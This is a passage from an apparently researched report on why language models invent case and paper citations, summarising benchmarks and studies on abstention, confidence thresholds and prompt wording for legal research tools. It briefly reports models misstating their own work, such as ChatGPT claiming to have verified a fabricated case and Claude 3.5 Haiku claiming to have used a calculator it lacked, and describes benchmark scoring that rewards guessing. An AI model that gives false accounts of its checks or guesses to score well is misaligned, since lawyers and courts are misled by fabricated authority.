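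The theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer with no pattern behind it. In a case citation, the parties' names fit that assumption fairly well, but the year doesn't. The bound is also an average over questions as common as those in the training text. A lawyer's request for authority on how an airline's bankruptcy affects a Montreal Convention claim is much rarer, so the risk is probably higher than the average.

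Kalai, Nachum and colleagues reach the same conclusion about one-off details in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a peer-reviewed version of this work published in *Nature* in April 2026.

Some other errors go away when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spells out the word letter by letter and finds the one D. This works because the question contains all the information needed to answer it, but reasoning cannot recover the name of a case that the model never stored.

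### Which references a model can recall

Niimi (2025) directly tested the link between rarity and invention in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*. He asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of twenty computer-science topics. His prompt included an instruction much like the operator's, telling the model to leave blank any field it was unsure of, such as the journal or the page numbers. He then looked up all 100 references by hand in Google Scholar.

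Fifteen references were completely correct. Another 68 matched real papers but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper. One of the invented references that Niimi reproduces has no volume or page numbers. GPT-4.1 may have followed the instruction for those fields while inventing the paper itself.

Niimi's prompt required GPT-4.1 to return five papers as structured data and nothing else, so the model had no natural way to say that it could recall fewer. Niimi accepts that this effectively ruled out "I don't know" as a response. His figures describe what the model could recall when it had to answer, and it might have invented less if the prompt had allowed it to decline.

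He used the number of times other works cite a paper as a stand-in for how often the training text mentions it. Among the references that existed, those with more citations matched the real record more closely (correlation 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count). At around 90 citations, the model began to shift from composing a plausible record to reproducing the real one, and from about 1,250 it reproduced records almost word for word. Both thresholds come from 100 references in one field and one model, so they are rough guides at best.

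As citation counts rose, GPT-4.1 became reliable on titles and first authors before other details. It rarely got the co-authors or the journal right for papers with fewer than about a thousand citations, and volume and page numbers stayed unreliable even for famous papers. Niimi attributes this to where the details appear, since blogs and lectures often mention a paper's author and title but not its page numbers, which appear in reference lists. Readers who judge a reference by whether it sounds familiar are therefore checking the details the model is most likely to get right.

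The year of publication showed no relation to citation count. Niimi thinks the model guesses a year from the period when a topic was active. But it may have copied the year from his prompt, which asked for recent papers and contained a template with 2023 filled in. All four of the faulty references he analyses in detail are dated 2023.

Heavy citation doesn't fully prevent these errors either. GPT-4.1 gave a faulty reference for a paper with 19,612 citations, on a technique called generative adversarial networks. It listed the correct authors but gave the title as "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", which is not the title of any paper by them. The lead author had written two papers with nearly identical titles, other people had written surveys of the subject, and the model seems to have blended them. The invented citations in Mata and Lexos that kept a real volume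 number but changed the rest look like the same kind of blend.

Niimi expects the pattern to hold for legal precedents, though he tested none. The contrast between Iqbal and Varghese in the Mata brief fits the pattern. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, but Niimi cites a larger study of 1,000 references in which GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash still invented some. The newer models' thresholds may be quite different.

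### Why a guess scores better than a blank

Pretraining explains why a model guesses, but developers train it further before release, partly to stop it from stating falsehoods. OpenAI's second claim explains why the model still states some after that training. Developers compare their models on public tests, and most of those tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that scoring, a guess with even a 1 per cent chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

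If two models have the same knowledge, but one admits when it is unsure and the other always guesses, the guesser will get a few extra questions right by luck and rank higher. The researchers found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined reward guessing in this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing false statements.

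This establishes that there is an incentive, but not how large its effect is. Developers can train a model to abstain even if it scores lower as a result, and some do. But the incentive conflicts with the operator's instruction, under which the model should leave a blank rather than guess.

OpenAI proposes that test designers charge for errors and tell the model the price. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1−t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. Let p be the model's chance of being right. If it answers, its expected score is

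p − (1−p) × t/(1−t)

Answering is worthwhile when this is above zero. Multiplying by (1−t) gives p(1−t) > (1−p)t. The pt terms cancel, leaving p > t, so the model should answer only if its confidence is higher than the threshold.

At a threshold of 0.9, the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 points. If a model is 70 per cent sure of a citation, its expected score for giving it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2, so abstaining, which scores 0, is better. The same citation would be worth giving at a threshold below 0.7.

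| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 70 per cent confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary scoring) | 0 | 0.7 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.2 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.0 | Abstain |

(OpenAI's paper prints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

"Cite only real sources" doesn't specify a threshold, but read literally it sets t at 1, where the penalty for an error is unlimited and only certain claims are worth stating. Nothing a model writes from memory is certain, so it would have to cite nothing. If it does cite something, it is applying a lower threshold, set by its training, that the operator can't see. An operator can write a number into the prompt, and the next section covers experiments with such wording.

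A stated confidence threshold would still leave errors, even in a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose a brief contains twenty citations and the model is right to be 95 per cent confident in each. If the errors are independent, the chance that all twenty are real is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36 per cent. At 99 per cent confidence, the chance is about 82 per cent, so nearly one brief in five would contain at least one false citation.

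### What a model registers about its own knowledge

Models have some information about the quality of their own memory, and an instruction can prompt them to use it. The four-step argument would be too strong if it implied otherwise.

Anthropic's researchers examined part of this mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku and published their findings in 2025 in Transformer Circuits Thread, their series on the internal workings of language models. They studied "features", patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to recognisable concepts. The model wrote that Michael Batkin, an unknown name, plays pickleball when they gave it a sentence about him to complete as plain text, but when they put the question to it as a chat assistant, it replied with an apology that it could find no record of him.

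In the assistant setting, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default, and features for familiar names and known answers suppress them. A question about Michael Jordan activates the familiar-name features, which weaken the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball". The researchers tested this by switching on the known-answer features for Michael Batkin, and the model named a sport apparently at random, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same features for Michael Jordan, the model sometimes gave a reply that suggested uncertainty.

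In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues had already reported similar signals. They found directions in models' internal activity that track whether the model recognises a particular athlete or film, and Anthropic's work builds on theirs.

The mechanism can fail, and one of Anthropic's examples involves a citation. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less familiar name. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the known-answer features, even though the model did not have the answer. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer about Karpathy too.

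The signal in this example seems to depend on whether the name is familiar, but the user needs to know whether the model has stored the particular fact. Legal citations often attach familiar names to obscure facts. Korean Air Lines, the Eleventh Circuit and the Montreal Convention would be familiar to a model that had never stored a decision connecting them. Nobody has traced the same features in a fabricated case citation, so applying this explanation to one remains a conjecture.

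The researchers describe limits to this evidence. They got clear effects only by pushing the features far beyond their normal range, and switching on the unknown-name features did not make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism, and they studied it in one model with a handful of questions.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and three other models 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each, and recorded the probability each model put on its chosen answer. They then asked the same questions again with a fifth option to abstain, and told the models that it was "better to be safe than sorry". The models tended to abstain on questions where their confidence had been low. Confidence had about ten times as much effect on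 abstention as the other factors the researchers tested, such as the topic and wording of the question.

To show that confidence caused the models to abstain, the researchers altered the internal signal for high confidence in one of them, Gemma 3 27B. The model abstained less often when they strengthened the signal and more often when they weakened it. Finally, they told the models to abstain below a stated level of confidence and varied that level. The models used their confidence to apply the rule, which is good evidence that an instruction can get a model to act on its internal confidence signal.

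Other results from the same work show why the signal is not enough. The models' abstentions also tracked their verbal confidence, the rating they gave when the researchers showed them their own answer and asked how sure they were. That rating separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the probabilities did. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4 per cent of the questions despite the same cautious wording that worked on the other models, and Kumaran and colleagues left it out of the analysis.

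A low-confidence answer can still be correct. To build their signal for Gemma, the researchers compared 25 confident answers, averaging 64 per cent confidence, with 25 unconfident ones, averaging 29 per cent. All 50 were correct. A rule to answer only above 50 per cent confidence would have discarded correct answers from the unconfident group.

Multiple choice is also easier than citing, because the right answer was always among the options and the models only had to recognise it. They could also abstain in a single step. A citation takes many tokens, and the model may have to decide to abstain before it writes the first one. In a different experiment, Transformer Circuits Thread describes Claude 3.5 Haiku starting to write forbidden instructions in response to a harmful request and stopping only when it reached a new sentence. If citations work the same way, a model that has written "*Varghese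 v.*" will usually go on to supply a defendant, a volume and a page.

A user also cannot rely on the model's account of what it did. When Anthropic's researchers gave Haiku a calculation it could not do directly, it claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none. They found no sign of a real calculation inside the model. ChatGPT's claim to have double-checked the Varghese case was the same kind of statement.

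This evidence suggests that telling a model to cite only real sources should reduce fabrication but not eliminate it. The instruction can make the model hold back when its signal of doubt is strong, as it was for Michael Batkin. It should help less when the model recognizes a name but lacks the fact, as with Karpathy, because the model then has the wrong signal. The remaining fabricated citations should involve names and courts that readers also find familiar.

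### Whether fabrication is inevitable

Researchers disagree about whether models can ever stop fabricating, though much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what the model is allowed to do. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli call hallucination "inevitable" in the title of a 2024 paper that OpenAI cites as an example of the view it rejects. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) also has the claim in its title.

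OpenAI's researchers dispute the claim that hallucination is inevitable. They describe a system that combines a calculator with a database of fixed questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. Because this system never hallucinates, they hold that errors are inevitable only for base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. A system that can decline to answer need not give a false answer even when no computer could find the true one in a reasonable time, as with the content of an encrypted message.

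The theorem about one-off facts is consistent with both positions because it applies only to calibrated models. OpenAI reproduces measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after further training. Released models may therefore fall outside the theorem, in which case they could fabricate less than its bound requires, but would not necessarily do so. In its announcement of the paper, OpenAI still described hallucinations as "stubbornly hard to fully solve".

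Whether a model will ever fabricate is a separate question from how often it will. Kalai and Vempala noted in 2023 that a model which gives every possible text some probability, as most do, must have some chance of writing a false one. They considered that point trivial and set out to estimate the rate. *Innovation* (2026) distinguishes the two claims in its review of their work and notes that one form of their bound becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough relative to the number of statements it leaves out. To remove that limit, Kalai and Vempala needed a further assumption about how probabilities are spread over unseen statements. The rate matters more to a law firm than the possibility, since a model that fabricated one citation in ten million would be safer than most human drafters.

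Abstention can eliminate fabrication without making a system useful. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) observes that a system that abstains on every question never hallucinates, and that the main issue is coverage, meaning how many questions a system can answer correctly while making no false statements.

Niimi's figures suggest roughly what would happen if a model with GPT-4.1's memory could abstain perfectly. Asked for the same 100 complete references, it would supply 15 and decline the other 85, most of which concern papers that exist. A real model has only a partial signal to go by, so a stricter threshold would probably make it withhold some of the 15 as well and still let a few invented references through.

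## Writing the instruction: what the wording changes

How much an instruction reduces fabrication depends on its wording and on what else the prompt requires. Researchers have measured this by giving a model the same questions with different instructions. In the test closest to a lawyer's use, *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) asked models to cite American case law from memory.

### Citing case law from memory

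Chen and colleagues used language models to turn 1,000 American court opinions from the past decade into questions that a lawyer might ask a colleague. One question concerns a passenger in a car that New Jersey police searched without a warrant after a traffic stop. The lawyer wants precedents showing that the search was unlawful. The answer key is the list of cases the court cited, so none of it is model-generated.

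The benchmark has 23,646 questions of five kinds, and 21 models answered them without search.

| Task | Questions | Lowest and highest score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Name the cases the court cited | 4,899 | 0.06 to 6.80 |
| Given a few of those cases, name the rest | 4,899 | 0.83 to 6.35 |
| Find and correct an error in a citation | 5,474 | 41.08 to 75.59 |
| Identify a case from an anonymous account of its facts | 1,997 | 34.62 to 74.00 |
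| Judge whether a named case supports a point | 6,377 | 67.04 to 96.07 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest on each of the first two tasks, but still below 7. SaulLM-54B, a model trained on legal text, scored about 4 on both.

These two scores are harsher than they look. They use a measure called F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × matching citations / (citations given + citations in the key)

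Suppose the court cited 15 cases and a model names five, four of which are on the court's list. Its score is 2 × 4 / (5 + 15), or 40 out of 100. Even if all five matched, it would score only 50. With lists of these lengths, an average of 6.8 means about two matching cases for every three questions, which is still very poor.

Chen and colleagues also report a misleading answer rate, which is the share of failed answers (those scoring 40 or less) that name a specific case instead of abstaining. The rate was above 94 per cent for 20 of the 21 models and 89 per cent for the other, GPT-5-mini. The answer with four good citations out of five would count as misleading, because it scores exactly 40.

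A real case also counts against the model if the court didn't cite it, even though a lawyer could make the same point with other cases. Chen and colleagues accept this because anyone can trace their answer key to an actual opinion, whereas nobody has a complete list of suitable cases. Their reviewers sorted a sample of the unmatched citations into non-existent cases, wrong references to real cases, real but irrelevant cases, and real cases that might be relevant, but Chen and colleagues published no counts. A misleading answer rate of 97 per cent therefore doesn't mean that 97 per cent of the answers contained an invented case.

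### Adding "do not guess"

Chen and colleagues then tested an instruction much like the one an operator would write, combining a ban on guessing with permission to abstain. It began "If you are not certain about the exact legal citation, do not guess," and then told the model to state that it couldn't verify the citation and to explain the legal issue briefly, without inventing case names or reporter details.

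Three small open models answered all 9,798 questions from the first two tasks twice, once with the instruction and once without. A fourth model, Qwen3-32B, judged the answers. The table gives the outcomes per 100 failed questions.

| Model | Named a case, original prompt | Named a case, with instruction | Abstained, original prompt | Abstained, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0 | 62.7 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
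| Qwen3-14B | 89.8 | 69.9 | 10.2 | 30.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 100.0 | 98.3 | 0.0 | 1.7 |

Llama became noticeably more cautious and Mistral hardly changed. None of the three models became more accurate. The share of correct answers fell from 0.1 per cent to zero for Qwen and stayed at zero for the other two. The instruction usefully replaced some bad citations with admissions of ignorance, but most of the bad citations remained, even for Llama.

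Because the models got almost nothing right, this test can't show how many correct answers a model would lose if the instruction led it to abstain. The accuracy figures may also be too low. In the main benchmark, with GPT-4o-mini as judge, the same three models scored between 1.5 and 6.3 out of 100 on these tasks, but under the new judge none scored above 0.1. Chen and colleagues counted any garbled verdict from the judge as a wrong answer, and they advise readers to compare each model only with itself.

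The instruction's position may also have weakened it. Chen and colleagues put it at the end of the user's message but kept a system prompt with instructions to act as a legal research expert and list the relevant citations directly. An operator, who controls the system prompt, can remove the demand for citations. That might make the added instruction more effective, but Chen and colleagues didn't test it.

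They also did not try the instruction on any of the large commercial models. Those models store more case law and usually follow instructions more closely, so the instruction would probably prevent more bad citations but also lose some correct ones. The main benchmark shows only that these models rarely abstain when the prompt tells them to list cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, named a specific case in 97 per cent of its failed answers.

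Even if an instruction greatly reduces the number of invented citations, the lawyer still has to check every citation. Suppose a stronger model produces 100 citations from memory, of which 60 are real and 40 invented. If "do not guess" removed 37 per cent of the invented ones, as it did with Llama, and none of the real ones, the list would have 60 real and 25 invented citations. Nearly three in ten would still be false, and nothing in the list would show which.

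### What else the prompt demands

Operators tend to focus on the instruction to cite real sources and overlook the rest of the prompt. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten commercial models for papers in four academic fields. His system prompt included the words "Only cite papers you are confident exist. List at least 8 papers." The second instruction works against the first, because a model that is confident of only three papers cannot follow both.

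Naser's results show how much fabrication can remain when the first sentence is included, but they don't measure its effect, because he tested no version without it. When the user asked for recent advances, 74.1 per cent of the references failed his check against three scholarly databases, compared with 55.0 per cent when the user asked for the most influential papers. All ten models did worse on recent work, by 12 to 24 percentage points. This fits the link Niimi found between rarity and fabrication.

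The absolute figures are probably too high. Naser's software counted a reference as hallucinated unless it matched a real paper very closely, and 58 per cent of its rejections were near misses. A model with web search checked 75 of these near misses and judged 71 to be real papers. The overall rates for the ten models ranged from 11.4 to 56.8 per cent under the strict rule and from 9.3 to 23.8 per cent under a looser one. The overall rates also seem to include a separate condition in which Naser gave the models real papers to choose from, because the average under the strict rule, about 42 per cent, is lower than the figure for either kind of request.

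Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) varied the demands more systematically in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* They asked four models 144 academic questions under five prompts, without search. The table shows what share of the two commercial models' citations the study's software could match to a real publication.

| What the prompt required | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
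| Five citations | 38.1% | 23.5% |
| Five citations from a set range of years | 11.9% | 1.9% |
| Eight citations, grouped by approach | 47.5% | 20.3% |
| Five citations, and no claim to have access to memorised training documents | 34.9% | 17.5% |
| Eight citations with all of these constraints | 10.6% | 0.5% |

The date range did by far the most damage. All the ranges ended in 2025 and most covered only a few years, so they pushed the models towards papers that few training texts mention. Even so, at most 2.7 per cent of the models' citations fell outside the range. A model can meet the date requirement whether or not the paper exists, because it has access to the year it has just written. An operator who checked only the dates would conclude that the prompt was working.

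When asked for more citations, Claude Sonnet gave a higher share of real ones. A broad survey may let a model choose works it knows well, whereas a narrow question does not. GPT-4o's share fell slightly, which could be chance. The ban on claiming access to training documents, which a company might add for legal reasons, had little effect on how many citations were real. But under it, the models supplied fewer DOIs, the permanent identifiers that let a reader find a paper, so their references were harder to check.

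Some of the unmatched citations in this experiment are real. The software put many of them in a middle category for uncertain cases. When the researchers looked up 35 of these by hand, they found that 16 were fabricated and four were real, but they couldn't settle the other 15.

Asking for short answers can also make a model worse at rejecting false premises. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing company Giskard, built a benchmark called *Phare* and ran it on 17 models. Some of its questions rest on false stories, such as a satirical report that another country would send elite police to guard French institutions after an election. Compared with neutral system prompts, prompts that asked for short answers made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting the false stories, by up to 20 per cent. The researchers suggest that a short answer leaves no room for the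 explanation needed to reject a false premise. They didn't test citations, but a legal tool that must answer in one line has the same difficulty, since "I found no case on this, and the nearest authority points the other way" takes more words than a case name.

Ten of the 17 models were also significantly worse, by up to 15 per cent, at correcting a false claim when the user stated it confidently. Lawyers usually write to a model as advocates, with the conclusion already in the request, as Seth did in the Kansas patent case. An operator can't control how users phrase their requests, but can design a form with separate fields for the legal question and the side the lawyer is on.

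### Permission to abstain, and its price

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta, 2025) provides the best evidence that a system prompt can make models abstain. It contains 20 sets of questions, and more than 35,000 of the questions have no proper answer. In one, the user gives a drug's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, without stating the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise or concern events after the model's training.

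Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt that described the situations in which a model should not give a definite answer. With this prompt, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often, and the share of abstentions that were appropriate did not fall significantly.

That result is encouraging, but unnecessary abstentions can increase even when precision stays the same. Suppose a model abstains 100 times and 90 of those abstentions are appropriate. If the new prompt doubles its abstentions at the same precision, the model withholds 20 answers it should have given, up from 10. Whether this matters depends on the job. A lawyer who receives an unnecessary "not confirmed" loses a few minutes on a search they ought to do anyway, while filing a citation to a case that doesn't exist can lead to a fine. It therefore makes sense to accept many unnecessary abstentions for legal citations,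 but there is less reason to accept them in a tool that helps staff brainstorm search terms.

The system prompt may work less well for citations than it did for these questions. The question about the dog leaves out its weight, and the model can detect that omission from the text. Nothing in a request for a citation shows that the model only half-remembers a case, so the model can rely only on its uncertain sense of its own memory.

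Extra reasoning does not reliably help a model to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues found that, when abstaining was the right response, two reasoning models did so 24 per cent less often on average than the ordinary models they were made from. Their written reasoning often included doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but answer it anyway. Both results concern models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. An operator can still ask for doubts to appear in the answer, where the reader will see them.

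In *Multi-model assurance analysis*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a cautionary prompt keeps models from building on false information in a request. They gave the models case notes that each contained an invented clinical detail, and counted a failure when a model elaborated on it. The prompt reduced the average failure rate across models from 66 to 44 per cent. GPT-4o had the best result, with a fall from 53 to 23 per cent. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each word, made no significant difference.

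The legal equivalent would be a user who asks for the holding of Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, a fabricated case, believing it is real. If the medical figures carried over, a cautionary prompt would prevent a substantial share of such errors, but GPT-4o would still explain the invented holding about one time in four. The comparison is loose, since a model may recognise an odd clinical term more easily than an unfamiliar case name.

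### Asking the model to check its own answer

Many users add a line such as "check each citation before you finish". Schwartz's question to ChatGPT was a self-check of this kind, and LegalCiteBench gives some idea of how well such checks work in general. The models it tested scored far higher when they judged citations than when they produced them, which at first seems to support self-checking. Chen and colleagues conclude that verification is easier than generation.

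The scoring rules weaken that conclusion. In the task of finding an error in a citation, a judge gave five points for a fully correct answer. It gave two points for alleging an error in a correct citation or for spotting a real error without supplying the right correction. A model that alleged an error every time and never corrected one would earn two points out of five on every question, or 40 out of 100. Sixteen of the 21 models scored between 41 and 48. Other mixtures of mistakes could produce similar scores, but these scores are weak evidence that the models can tell a right volume number from a wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best at recalling citations, scored 45. SaulLM-54B scored 76, much higher than the rest.

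The models did better at judging whether a named case supports a point, but some of those questions may require only careful reading. One published example describes a Utah probate decision by name, and the question is whether the lawyer can cite a Kansas hospital case for the same principle. A model can spot that mismatch without having heard of either case. When a model reviews its own draft, there is usually no such mismatch to spot, because the invented case name is the same throughout.

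Self-checking from memory can also do harm. A model that misidentifies a correct citation as an error may replace it with a false one, and its statement that it has checked the list will reassure readers who should have checked the citations themselves.

Asking the same question several times in separate conversations is a better use of the model. Naser ran each prompt three times. References that a model gave in only one run matched a real paper 28.6 per cent of the time, compared with 88.9 per cent for those it gave in at least two. Agreement between models was even more informative, with 95.6 per cent of titles real when three or more models gave them, against 16.5 per cent when only one did. A model tends to repeat a reference it has stored and to make up a different one each time if it has none stored, just as DeepSeek made up different birthdays for Kalai.

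Repetition costs three times as much to run, and about one in nine repeated references still fails to match. It also favours famous works. An operator who kept only the repeated references would discard those that appeared once, more than a quarter of which were real. In law, an obscure decision from the right court may be what the client needs.

### Thresholds, tool calls and warnings

A confidence threshold replaces "do not guess" with a number, for example by telling the model to cite a case only if it is at least 90 per cent sure. Kumaran and colleagues showed that models can apply such a rule to multiple-choice questions, but none of the citation experiments described here used one. An operator who wants to try it should be ready to adjust the number, because a model that is "90 per cent" sure may be right only 60 per cent of the time. To find out, the operator has to look up a batch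 of the model's citations and see how many are correct.

A model can obey an instruction to call a search tool without knowing anything about its own memory, and the operator can check the logs to see whether it made the call. But the model may still put wrong details into the request. Le Jeune and colleagues tested tool calls in which the user had left out a required detail, and found that models tended to invent it instead of holding back the call. In another example from *Phare*, a user asked for restaurants near Kumbo, a town at 6.2 degrees north, and the model searched at 4.2 degrees. A legal assistant that guesses the jurisdiction in the same way could return real cases from the wrong state.

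AI companies have tried some of these instructions in their own products. In August 2024, users found that the prompts in a test version of Apple's macOS included "Do not hallucinate" and an instruction not to make up factual information.

Anthropic took another approach in the system prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it published the same summer. It instructed Claude to tell users, whenever it cited particular articles, papers or books, that it had no search or database and might hallucinate citations, so they should double-check them. Claude also had to give a warning about very obscure topics, those likely to appear only once or twice on the internet, which are close to the one-off facts in Kalai and Vempala's theorem. Claude could follow the citation instruction without knowing which of its citations were false, but a real case such as Ashcroft v. Iqbal would carry the same warning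 as the invented Varghese.

| Type of instruction | Example | What the model needs to follow it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | "Do not invent cases." | Knowledge of which cases exist | False confidence in the output |
| Permission to abstain | "If you can't confirm a case, write that. An answer without citations is fine." | A signal of doubt | Some refusals where the model knew the answer |
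| Confidence threshold | "Cite a case only if you are 90 per cent sure." | Well-calibrated confidence | More refusals as the number rises |
| Self-check | "Review every citation before you finish." | Better information on the second look than on the first | Extra time, false reassurance, damage to correct citations |
| Order to call a tool | "Search the database before you name a case." | A connected tool and the right search terms | Delay, search fees, no answer where the database has gaps |
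| Warning to the reader | "Tell the user that citations may be false." | Nothing more | Readers learn to ignore it |

A ban on all citations did work in these experiments. In Naser's control condition, the system prompt told the models to explain a topic without citing any papers or authors, and his software found no formal citations in 3,030 answers. This mainly shows that models can obey a ban on citing. Naser takes it as evidence that models don't cite unless asked, but the prompt had forbidden citations. An operator whose tool has no search function can ban citations, have the model explain the legal issue and suggest search terms, and leave a person to find the cases.

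### A sample instruction

The following passage is for a legal research assistant whose operator has connected it to a case-law database. The passage relies mainly on the order to search and the permission to abstain.

> Search the case-law database before you name any case. If the request doesn't state the jurisdiction, ask for it before you search. Cite a case only if the database returned it in this conversation. Copy its name, reference and any quotation from the returned text, and link to the record. If no case supports the user's point, write "No supporting authority found" and describe the closest cases you found, including any that go against the user. An answer with no citations is acceptable. If the user mentions a case that the database does not contain, write that you could not find it, and do not describe what it decided. State any doubt about a case next to its citation, even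 if this makes the answer longer. Do not write that you have checked or verified a citation, because a lawyer will do that.

Nobody has tested this exact passage, so any prediction of its effect has to be based on its parts. Most of the benefit should come from the instruction to search, because it changes where the citation comes from. Requiring the model to copy from the database gives it a text to check its words against, but it can still copy inaccurately or cite a real case for something the case does not support. The third paragraph removes the quota in Naser's prompt, so it should produce more answers without citations, including some where better search terms would have found an authority.

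The fourth paragraph should help with invented cases that users include in their prompts, but the medical results suggest that it will sometimes fail. The last paragraph keeps the model from offering the kind of reassurance that Schwartz received, but it doesn't make the citations more accurate.

If the database connection fails, the passage loses most of its value. The model may abstain, as the instruction requires, or it may cite from memory, as the small models in LegalCiteBench did most of the time even when explicitly asked not to guess. The operator's software should therefore block the answer when no search has taken place, rather than leave that decision to the model.

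An operator can measure the rest in a trial before anyone relies on the tool. The trial needs questions with known answers and some for which no authority exists, each run with and without the passage. For every answer, a person records whether the citations are real and support the point, or, if the tool declined to answer, whether it was right to do so. If the trial produces 300 citations and none is invented, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a firm that files 2,000 citations a year could expect about 20 invented ones.

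## Choosing a model: what only the developer can change

Two models given identical prompts can produce very different results in such a trial. Much of the difference comes from training, which the developer completes before the operator writes a prompt. Operators can choose a model but usually can't retrain it, so it helps to know how much models differ and whether newer ones fabricate less.

### Eight versions of ChatGPT

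Liu and colleagues, the Princeton researchers who sorted citation errors into five kinds, also tested this for case law. They gave eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, the same 92 prompts, which asked them to draft documents like those in which courts had found fabricated citations. Each model had been the default for free ChatGPT users at some point between late 2023 and late 2025, so people without a lawyer, and many lawyers, were likely to use it. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, and the researchers checked all of them in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions.

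The GPT-3.5 models fabricated about 25 per cent of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23 per cent for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, but was 6.57 per cent for GPT-5.1, about a quarter of the GPT-3.5 rate. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001), but it is measured from the best of the other seven models, so it looks steeper than it would against a typical GPT-4o model. If each model produced about 1,000 citations, the 1.23 per cent represents only a dozen false ones. The results don't show that newer models are worse in general.

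All these rates are lower bounds because the researchers counted a citation as wrong only if the case did not exist or its name did not match its reference. For example, one citation gave "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" as the case at 995 F.2d 348, but Westlaw lists *Malcolm v. National Gypsum* there. The researchers did not count invented quotations, wrong page numbers or misstated holdings if the case was real. Elrod observed that such errors are now common in court papers, so the true share of defective citations is probably much higher.

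The paper's description of the experiment doesn't state whether the models could search the web. If they couldn't, the rates apply to models answering without sources, and a tool connected to a case-law database should do better. If GPT-5.1 could search and still fabricated one citation in fifteen, the result is more worrying.

The rates also depend on the task. GPT-4o did far worse when Zhao, Tang and Qian asked it for academic papers. Their stricter matching explains part of the gap, but a legal draft also lets a model use the famous cases that lawyers cite for standard points, while a request for papers on a narrow topic forces it towards works it has barely memorized.

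Newer models also leave more for a lawyer to check, because they put more citations in each document and cite less famous cases. Half of the cases that GPT-3.5 cited had more than 500 citations in other decisions, whereas the median for the GPT-4o models was as low as 105. Obscure cases may suit the argument better, but a lawyer is less likely to recognise them. Obscurity alone can't explain GPT-5.1's higher fabrication rate, since the GPT-4o models cited the least famous cases and one of them had the lowest rate.

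### Forty citations in one brief

The same calculation as for the earlier brief of twenty citations turns these rates into a risk for a whole document. If each citation has a probability p of being false, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false citation among n is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A brief with 40 citations has a 1 − 0.9877⁴⁰, or about 39 per cent, chance of containing at least one fabrication at GPT-4o's rate, and about a 93 per cent chance at GPT-5.1's. To have a 95 per cent chance of a brief with no fabrications, a firm would need a model that invents about one citation in 780, and the best rate in the Princeton experiment is nearly ten times that.

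Errors are probably not independent, though. A brief on an obscure question makes the model rely repeatedly on cases it has only partly memorized. A brief on a familiar question may contain no false citations. Clustering leaves the average number of errors unchanged but puts them in fewer briefs. The last column of the table shows an extreme case, in which all the errors fall in a quarter of the briefs.

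| Fabrication rate per citation | Average number of false citations in 40 | Chance of at least one, errors independent | Chance of at least one, errors confined to a quarter of briefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13% | 0.05 | 5% | 5% |
| 1.23% (GPT-4o, mid-2024) | 0.5 | 39% | 22% |
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1) | 2.6 | 93% | 25% |

With clustering this strong, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 would put false citations in almost the same share of briefs, but each affected brief would contain about two from GPT-4o or ten or eleven from GPT-5.1. The larger cluster is easier to notice. If a lawyer looks up three random citations in a brief of 40, the chance of finding at least one false citation is 59 per cent when ten are false and 7.5 per cent when only one is.

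The real pattern probably lies between the two columns. In the scientific papers that Zhao, Wang and colleagues examined, fabricated references mostly appeared one or two at a time among real ones. Feldman's brief in the Flycatcher case had 14 among 60, but the examples that reach court are the worst ones.

### Right, wrong and declined

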